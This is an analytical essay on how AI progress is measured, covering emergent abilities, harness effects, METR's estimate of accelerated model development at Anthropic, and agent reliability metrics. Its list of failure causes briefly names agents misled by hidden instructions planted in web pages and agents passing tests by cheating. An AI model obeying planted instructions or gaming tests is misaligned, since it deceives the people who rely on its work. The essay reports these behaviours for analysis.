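Researchers had already argued about this effect of scoring before agents became common. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, while a version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) began to succeed.

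Wei and colleagues knew that strict scoring of long answers might partly explain the sudden gains. They doubted it was the whole explanation, because they also saw such gains on tasks where the model only had to choose a category.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method explained most of the apparent jumps in capability. They gave arithmetic problems to models of the GPT-3 family and graded the same answers twice. Larger models seemed to improve suddenly when an answer had to be completely right, but the improvement was smooth when the score counted how much of each answer was wrong. With a larger set of questions, the small models scored above zero even on the strict measure.

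"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that supplied many of the reported examples of emergent abilities. More than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities there appeared under just two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave a point only if the model rated the correct option as the most likely. The paper also reports producing apparent emergent abilities on purpose in networks that process images, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

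Later work has supported parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, including school mathematics and a broad exam, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction reached a certain level, and then their scores began to rise. The same pattern appeared when the scoring gave partial credit, so strict scoring can't explain every threshold.

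In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found another way for a gradual change to look sudden. They trained the same small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, each run either learned the skill or didn't, with little in between, and the share of runs that learned it changed gradually with model size. A developer who trained only one model at each size would see a jump, and the size at which it appeared would depend partly on chance.

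A smooth curve is more useful if someone can find it in advance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took models that were still guessing at a task and gave them extra training on it, which made the ability appear in weaker models than usual. From how the threshold for the ability moved, they could sometimes predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing. That is helpful, but modest compared with the increases in computing between generations of leading models.

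Tests of agents should record how far each attempt got as well as whether it succeeded. The UK institute did this, and its step counts make the result for Mythos much less surprising. Partial scores can also mislead if the hard part of a job comes at the end. An agent might write 95% of a program but lack the one idea needed to make it work.

### One model with two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness, which runs every developer's model the same way. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a second harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long session. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models.

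Scores rose 70 points in six weeks, from Opus 5's 30% to Astra's 99.9%, but 37 of those points came from a change of harness. Under the same harness, Astra scored 33 points higher than Opus 5. Someone who saw only the 30% and the 99.9% might well take the rise for a breakthrough. Opus 5 might also have scored higher with software designed for it by Anthropic, so even the 33 points may not measure the difference between the best that each company could offer.

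The harness also affects the long records. Before each evaluation, METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness that suits it and fixes any failures unrelated to ability. This gives a fairer estimate of the model's ability than using the same harness for every model, but part of any rise in the time horizon may then come from the harness.

### Public releases and internal models

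Outsiders also see only the models that companies choose to release. A company may improve its models every few weeks, but if it releases one every six months, the public sees six months of improvement at once. The effect is strongest when a company leaves some models unreleased, because progress looks slow until the next release and then looks sudden.

Claude Mythos Preview is the main example of a model that one index shows as a jump and another does not. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's index, the ECI. On AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, it made about six months' progress in two. Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of the difference, but his best guess is that AECI contains more programming and agent tasks, while high-end mathematics has more influence on the ECI.

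The size of the apparent speed-up depends heavily on where the new trend begins. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* compares two of Anthropic's estimates. If the faster trend starts with Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it starts with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate relies on very few models released within two months, so it may be turning a single good result into an annual rate. It also doesn't match the size of the rise very well, since 67.4 points a year would add about 11 points in two months, and the gain read off the graph is only about 8.

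Progress after Mythos is evidence of whether it was a jump or part of a faster trend. If it was a jump, later models should have continued at the old rate from a higher level. Mythos was about four months ahead of the old trend, so by October 2026 the year's progress would have equaled about 16 months of progress at the old rate. If the pace had roughly doubled instead, it would have equaled nearly 24 months.

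The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three internal Anthropic models, which outsiders know as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October, respectively. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at public models could argue that capability jumped at Mythos and otherwise improved at an unchanged rate. He thinks the internal models make that argument untenable, because progress continued at the faster pace when they are included.

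### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and, if so, how much of the increase came from using AI for research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked with Anthropic's data. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and included about fifteen interviews. Anthropic provided benchmark results for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, staff numbers and internal surveys. It didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

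The central measurement compares how fast AECI scores grew before and after October 2025. METR estimates that they have grown 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic published an earlier figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. The Argentine news site Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

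Taking the other evidence into account as well, METR concludes that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, mostly AI that assists human researchers, but considers that share very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

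The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts for noise in the scores but not for METR's choices in analysing them. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. When METR includes models from all developers, it gets 1.4. METR suggests that the estimate for Anthropic alone may be higher because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

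The best score on Epoch AI's public index has grown at nearly the same rate since GPT-5 as in the year before, which is another reason for caution. This doesn't contradict METR outright, because the index leaves out the unreleased models, covers all companies and probably gives less weight to programming. Even so, someone without access to Anthropic's data would have had little reason to conclude that the rate of progress had doubled.

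Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the removed evidence. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check but says the details would have shown other companies how to go faster.

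Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in an August document that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which saw the private version of the document, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little statistically, but Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pace as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

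METR says its estimate could be too high because AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress on those may be faster than progress on other work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes risen less than the models' practical usefulness.

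The worry about easily checked tasks has some independent support. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks of this kind greatly overstate what agents can do in real research, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents still fail at more than half of internal research tasks of two to four hours. Naam's objection is mainly about how capable agents are in real work and how fast they are improving there, so Anthropic's scores on checkable tasks could still have started rising faster.

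### How faster progress differs from a jump

If METR is right, Anthropic has moved about a year ahead of its old trend without needing a large jump from any one model. A laboratory that finishes a new model every two months would make about four months of progress at the old rate with each model, instead of two. A forecaster who noticed the faster pace early could have predicted the later models fairly well, which wouldn't be possible if progress came in isolated jumps.

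Faster progress could still become abrupt if each advance speeds up the next. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, discusses the possibility in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She first asks how much AI must be helping individual researchers for overall progress to double. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power, and the growth of computing power hasn't sped up. If each used to contribute half of the progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

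Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, and output grows only with the square root of labour. Researchers would therefore need to do four to nine times as much work to find better methods two to three times as fast from the same experiments. Since good ideas also become harder to find, she estimates that they would now need to do perhaps ten times as much. Anthropic's staff gave an average of about twelve times in informal polls, though METR regards those polls as very weak evidence.

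If more capable models then make the researchers faster still, each further advance could take less time than the last. Suppose the next year's worth of progress at the old rate takes six months, the year's worth after that takes three, and so on. Unlimited years of progress would then fit into twelve months. Each model would improve on the last by a reasonable amount, and the curve would have no break, but to everyone else the change would feel much like a jump. Real progress would run into some limit first. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

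A real jump must stand far above trend on a graded score with an unchanged harness, and it must still stand out when the developer's unreleased models are added to the data. None of the cases so far clearly meets these criteria. ARC-AGI-3 has too short a history. The network attack looks much less sudden when measured by steps completed than by attacks completed. Mythos looks like an early part of a faster trend once the later internal models are included.

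Measured capability could still jump on some of METR's new tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a future model suddenly produced several useful designs, it would look like a new ability, but because each design is judged either useful or not, the score could stay at zero while the designs steadily improved. To tell gradual improvement from a sudden jump, the staff could also grade parts of each design, such as whether its question is worthwhile and whether its scoring works.

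The best candidate for a real jump is in the perplexity figures that OpenAI recently published. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before developers train it to be an assistant. It varies continuously and doesn't involve a harness, and OpenAI's figures include an internal model. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved enormously by GPT-6.2. There were models between the last two, so this may have been several quick gains instead of one. Ord suspects that the pattern comes from how OpenAI measured perplexity, and OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of text.

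Even if the leap is real, there was no matching leap in the ECI. The best score rose steadily both while perplexity was flat and after perplexity began to improve. During the flat years, most of the gains at OpenAI seem to have come from later stages of training and from reasoning. The overall trend can therefore stay smooth even when the sources of progress change a lot. When the figures came out, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the related point that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on the scale. Even a perfect forecast of perplexity wouldn't have shown when models would be able to break into a network.

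## Whether reliability is keeping pace with capability

Benchmark scores and time horizons are averages over many tasks and attempts. Someone who depends on an agent also needs to know whether it fails on the same tasks every time, whether it can tell when it has failed, and how much damage its failures do. Two agents with the same average can differ widely in all three.

### Two agents with equal accuracy

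Suppose a firm tests two agents on the same 100 customer requests, running each request five times. Both agents succeed in 80% of their runs. Agent A always gets the same 80 requests right and always fails on the other 20, which all involve foreign currencies. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every run of every request.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
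| Requests with at least one success in five attempts | 80% | 99.97% |
| Requests with five successes in five attempts | 80% | 33% |
| Requests with mixed results | 0% | 67% |

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance of succeeding every time pass^k. If an agent completes a request with probability p and the attempts are independent, these are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

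Agent B is the better choice if the firm has a test that can pick out the good attempts, because at least one of B's five attempts will almost certainly succeed. Without such a test, the firm would do better with Agent A, because it could send foreign-currency requests to a person and trust A with the rest, whereas it would have to check everything B does.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, use twelve metrics to measure the consistency, robustness, predictability and safety of agents.

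| Part of reliability | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the agent uses the same kinds of action each time |
| | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay similar |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors |
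| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or field names change |
| | Wording | Accuracy when someone rephrases the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | How far confidence is from the actual result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs in which the agent breaks no rule |
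| | Harm | How serious the violations are when it does break one |

For a task with observed success rate p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². Agent A scores 1 on every request, including those it always fails. Agent B would score 0.36 over very many runs. With five runs per request, it would average 0.49, because so few runs often agree by chance.

Each robustness metric is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when someone rewords its instructions therefore scores 0.9.

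Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. If Agent B reports 80% confidence after every run, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in deciding which runs to check. The Brier score rewards both qualities. It takes the squared difference between confidence and result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, and subtracts the average from 1. Agent B would score

1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.84,

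while an agent that always knew whether it had succeeded would score 1.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. They report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% could still have an excellent average.

### What the Princeton study found

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 open-ended tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative, changing bookings and issuing refunds while talking to a simulated customer. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26.

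The researchers ran every task five times and tried five paraphrases of each instruction. In separate tests, they introduced tool faults with 20% probability and changed details such as date formats. The agents rated their confidence after finishing, and a language model checked their runs for broken rules.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's structured customer service tasks make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks allow more ways to fail. They don't rule out other causes, such as the difficulty of the benchmarks. Even the moderate gains are uncertain, because τ-bench has only 26 tasks and failing one more lowers an agent's accuracy by almost four points.

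The separate metrics tell a more mixed story:

- Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many still did worse when someone reworded the request.
- Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
- Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.
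- Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers think larger models know more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more.

The researchers also corrected mistakes in their preprint. Their old consistency formula gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got no credit. Some agents also had access to GAIA's answers, either in a file or on websites that copied the benchmark. Together, these mistakes could have exaggerated the gap between accuracy and reliability, because the formula understated consistency and access to the answers may have inflated accuracy.

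According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the pattern held after the corrections and for the models the researchers added to the final version. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. They were among the newest models on the tracker in late November 2026, so it's unclear whether the pattern also holds for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

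### How small the gains are

The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an overall reliability score of 0.69. The most accurate succeeds 80.0% of the time and scores 0.85. The most accurate agent therefore fails about a quarter as often, while its reliability score is about half as far from perfect. On this comparison, reliability lags behind accuracy, but the gain in reliability is more than trivial.

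Most of the difference between the two agents comes from the Brier score, which rises from 0.43 to 0.81. Consistency rises only from 0.72 to 0.77 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.97. The Brier score also depends on accuracy. An agent that always claimed to be certain would have a Brier score equal to its success rate, so it would appear more predictable simply by succeeding more often. The most accurate agent scores 0.81, hardly better than the 0.80 it would get by always claiming certainty. Its discrimination score is 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For that agent at least, the gain in reliability may mostly reflect the gain in accuracy.

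Consistency may also improve slowly because an agent that always fails a task is as consistent as one that always succeeds. An agent that improves gradually from one to the other will succeed on only some runs along the way, so its consistency falls before it rises. On a benchmark with tasks of many difficulties, a better model will master some tasks and start succeeding occasionally on harder ones. Average consistency could therefore stay flat for years even as agents became more likely to succeed on every task. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the most accurate agent's 0.85, but mostly because it repeatedly fails the same tasks.

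This makes flat consistency weaker evidence of a lasting obstacle than it seems, but users still have to deal with the inconsistency. A score of 0.85 over five runs means between 16% and 23% of tasks had mixed results, depending on how evenly successes and failures were split. A firm that tried one of those tasks once and saw it succeed would be wrong to assume it would succeed again.

### Karpathy's nines

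High-stakes work needs failure rates far lower than those on the tracker. Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same amount of work comes from his years on self-driving cars at Tesla. In his account, a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. If each nine takes an amount of work w, then after a total amount of work W the failure rate is

10^(−W/w).

With constant effort, the failure rate falls by the same factor every year. Karpathy remembers gaining two or three nines in five years at Tesla, or one every 20 to 30 months. The growth of time horizons implies one every 13 to 23 months for agents. At two years per nine, going from one failure in ten to one in a billion, a gain of eight nines, would take 16 years. Aviation demands roughly that level of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours,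 though a flight hour and an agent's task aren't really the same unit.

The forecast changes a lot if effort grows. The table compares three cases in which the next nine of reliability would take two years at today's level of effort.

| | Next nine | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant effort, same work for each nine | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Effort doubles yearly, same work for each nine | 15 months | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |
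| Effort doubles yearly, each nine takes ten times the work of the last | 15 months | 33 months | 39 months | 40 months |

In the second case, reliability improves faster and faster. The third case is also plausible, because failures become harder to find as they become rarer. Ten thousand runs of an agent that succeeds 99% of the time give its developers about 100 failures to study, but at 99.99% they give about one. If finding failures takes most of the effort, even exponentially growing effort adds nines only at a slow, nearly steady pace. Simulators and difficult tests can produce failures faster, provided those failures resemble the ones that happen in use. Two or three nines at one company are too few to show whether the effort per nine stays constant.

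Effort may well grow quickly if agents do some of the work. Agent time per OpenAI researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) dates the start of that rise to May. But running time is a poor measure of useful work, and nobody has published how much agent time goes into making agents more reliable.

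### Marcus's objection to the 50% bar

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon chart in May 2026, some commentators worried that the model had exceeded the chart's range. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at a 50% success rate, which he considers a low and arbitrary bar. He said there was plenty of room left at 80%, and more at 95%, though nobody has data at 95% or 99%, so the curves might not continue there. He also argued that a chart requiring only 50% success doesn't measure reliable performance.

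The last claim is too strong. If success fell with task length in the same way for every model, doubling the 50% horizon would double the horizon at every other success rate too. The chart would then be a decent guide to progress in reliability, even though the tasks an agent could do reliably would be much shorter. But that pattern varies between models, and the 50% line alone doesn't show the variation. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models.

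The 80% horizon on METR's tasks rose from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to about three hours for Mythos in spring 2026, if the second-hand figure for Mythos is right. That is a doubling roughly every four months, close to the recent pace at 50%. The rise was interrupted at Opus 4.5, but Marcus himself says the two charts have the same general shape.

An 80% horizon still doesn't address most of his worry. Agents A and B would have the same 80% horizon, although only A's failures are easy to avoid. The measure also counts harmless and disastrous failures equally. METR can't estimate a 99% horizon with any confidence because it has too few tasks to measure such rare failures.

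Marcus also objects that METR's tasks come from software development and take a day or two at most, while an engineer may oversee a project for months. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, similarly argues that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, but many tasks at work depend on other people and have goals that may change along the way. Colleagues may also disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. To find out how much these differences matter, researchers need data from agents doing real work.

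### What happens inside the laboratories

OpenAI has published the most detailed data of this kind. For each task its researchers gave to agents, an AI classifier estimated how long a person would have taken and whether the agent succeeded. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that success rates had generally risen from January to July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and if those failed more often than the rest, the true success rates were lower.

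In a follow-up on 18 November, OpenAI gave success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
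| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI's researchers said that agents' seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took a lot of human effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Such mistakes make the agents less predictable as well as less accurate.

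A rough conversion to 50% horizons makes these figures easier to compare with METR's. If the tasks take three hours on average and the hazard rate is constant, the horizon rose from 1.4 hours in March to 2.7 hours in October. For the longer tasks, at an average of six hours, the same calculation gives a rise from 2.0 to 4.0 hours. Either way, the horizon about doubled in seven months, which matches METR's long-run pace but is slower than the four-month doubling of recent benchmarks.

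### Naam's critique

The writer Ramez Naam argues that this kind of data contradicts influential forecasts of AI progress. He estimates the length of task that agents inside OpenAI and Google can complete with 80% success, and compares it with an extrapolation that converts benchmark scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons. The extrapolation gives the best models of 1 September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

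He also thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. In a comparison that matches the models, *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, overestimates the horizon even more, by a factor of more than 100 for both companies.

The size of the gap depends on what Naam compares. The factor of 133 comes from comparing the best model available anywhere with the models that OpenAI's staff were using. When he compares the same models, the gap falls to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The 26.7 hours is also an extrapolation. Twelve minutes is about a fifteenth of the roughly three hours reported for Mythos on METR's own tasks, a gap that still matters a great deal.

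METR has never claimed that its horizons apply to all work. It expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to "range over several orders of magnitude", a spread wide enough to include even the larger of Naam's ratios. His criticism is therefore stronger against people who treat the horizon as a forecast of what agents can do in a real job than against METR's measurements.

Part of the gap may also come from differences in how task length is measured. METR's times are for someone with little or no knowledge of the project, such as a new contractor. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so if the classifier estimates how long one of them would need, a task it labels as 15 minutes might take METR's contractor an hour or more. The agent would then look several times worse at OpenAI even though it was just as capable.

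Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's newest model, broadly agrees with Naam's view. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and reports that people remain involved, even though some components are becoming automated. By contrast, METR found that Anthropic's models seem to be improving about twice as fast as before. Naam discusses the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of its competitors, but criticises the company for not publishing comparable success rates on internal tasks, which outsiders would need to check this.

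### Impossible tasks and changing tasks

Another reply to Naam is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for an analysis that the data can't support, or ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it has no permission to change. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but a company's records will contain them.

Even a modest share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. For example, an agent with a constant hazard rate might have a 50% horizon of 16 hours on possible tasks, but its 80% horizon could fall sharply if some impossible tasks were included.

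| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 h | 5 h 9 min |
| 10% | 13 h 34 min | 2 h 43 min |
| 15% | 12 h 15 min | 1 h 24 min |
| 19% | 11 h 8 min | 17 min |
| 20% or more | 10 h 51 min or less | none |

At 19%, the 80% horizon is about an eighteenth of its original length and the 50% horizon has lost less than a third, though the agent is just as good as before. An internal 80% horizon of 12 minutes could therefore mean either that agents are unreliable on almost everything or that they're fairly reliable on most tasks but hopeless on a fifth of them. A drawback of the higher bar Marcus prefers is that it makes the result more sensitive to bad tasks.

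But impossible tasks can't easily explain OpenAI's other figures. An agent with a 16-hour horizon should complete about 88% of possible three-hour tasks. To bring that down to the 46% OpenAI reports, nearly half the tasks would have to be impossible. Agents also succeeded twice as often in October as in March, so unless the tasks changed, many of the March failures must have been on possible tasks. It seems more likely that agents are considerably worse at real research tasks than at benchmark tasks of the same length, and that impossible tasks make the gap at 80% look larger than it is.

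The tasks probably did change. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have started giving agents different work as the models improved. They might delegate harder tasks to better agents, which would hide some of the progress. Or they might learn which tasks agents are good at and delegate more of those, which would exaggerate the progress. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and never improve. If monitoring grows from 30% to 60% of their work and coding makes up the rest, their overall success rate still rises from 41% to 57%.

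OpenAI's September data show signs of both effects. Researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, but the use of agents had also grown notably for technical help and monitoring, the kinds of work where agents succeed most often. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove either effect, because two tasks that take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

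OpenAI could settle much of this by repeating a fixed sample of old tasks with each new model and asking researchers to attempt some of them without an agent's help. The researchers' results would show how many tasks were impossible or badly specified. The researchers might also fail often, since METR's human testers succeeded only about half the time on 90-minute tasks.

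## Which failures of agents more reliability would remove

OpenAI's agents completed 46% of their two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, but that figure doesn't show why the other 54% failed. One agent may have mistyped a number, another may have met a file format it had never seen, and a third may have needed to know something nobody had told it. Making fewer errors per step would save the first agent's work, might save the second's and wouldn't help the third. What steady improvement can fix therefore depends on the causes of failure, and five matter most:

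- random slips: the agent can do the step and will usually succeed if it tries again;
- unfamiliar situations: it handles the ordinary version of a task but fails on an unusual one, often every time;
- missing abilities: it fails on every version, because the task needs something it can't do;
- hidden instructions: somebody has written a web page or document to make it misbehave;
- wrong targets: it achieves something other than what the person wanted, such as passing a test by cheating.

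### Random slips

More reliability would remove slips like those GPT-4.1 mini made in the 2025 Towers of Hanoi experiment, where it rarely got the same move wrong twice. Lower error rates and voting both work well against such slips.

Slips can do more harm than their frequency suggests when people can exploit them. Rabanser and four colleagues told an American standards agency that inconsistency is a security risk even if nobody attacks the agent (Princeton University, *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). They describe an airline agent that approves three of five identical refund requests. If the rules forbid that refund, a customer who asks three times has a 94% chance of getting it.

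Varying answers can also have a cause that voting doesn't fix. According to the same submission, a New York City government chatbot in 2024 gave ten journalists different, incorrect answers to the same question. Voting would only have selected one of the wrong answers.

Rabanser and his colleagues doubt that ordinary progress will make agents consistent enough for critical infrastructure, which they think needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. But they also suspect that developers, who have probably trained agents for calibration and rule-following, haven't yet trained them for consistency. If so, consistency should be fairly easy to improve once developers try.

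### Unfamiliar situations

An agent that processes expense claims may see thousands of ordinary hotel bills and then one handwritten Thai receipt dated 2569, in the Buddhist calendar used in Thailand. Engineers call such unusual cases the long tail. Each kind is rare, but there are so many kinds that the agent keeps encountering new ones.

Suppose that after N claims, or N miles of driving, the chance that the next situation is of a kind the system hasn't met before is

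C × N⁻ᵃ,

where C is a constant and a measures how quickly new kinds run out. To cut that chance tenfold, the system needs m times as much experience, where m⁻ᵃ = 1/10. That gives

m = 10^(1/a).

| Cut in the chance of meeting something new | Experience needed if a = 1 | Experience needed if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 10 times | 100 times |
| Hundredfold | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Thousandfold | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

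The exponent *a* depends on how steeply frequency drops from the most common kind of situation to the less common ones. If the second most common kind is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, and so on, *a* is 0.5. A value near 1 requires a much steeper drop. If the number of possible situations is limited, the system eventually meets nearly all of them, and the chance of something new then falls faster than the formula predicts.

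A firm can estimate its own long tail with the Good–Turing method, which divides the number of kinds of case seen exactly once by the total number of cases. If 150 kinds of claim have appeared exactly once among 10,000 claims, the chance that the next claim is of a new kind is about 1.5%. If that chance has fallen only to about 0.5% after 100,000 claims, a is close to 0.5.

A system's failure rate from new situations is the chance of meeting one multiplied by the chance of mishandling it. If the system goes from mishandling half of them to one in twenty, it cuts these failures tenfold and gains a nine without any extra experience. Researchers call the ability to handle new situations generalisation, and current models are often poor at it. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes tests in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. One problem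 asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days and mentions that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the count, but in 2025 all the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way.

### What driverless cars show about the long tail

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the best public record of a system working through its long tail of rare problems. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

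| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

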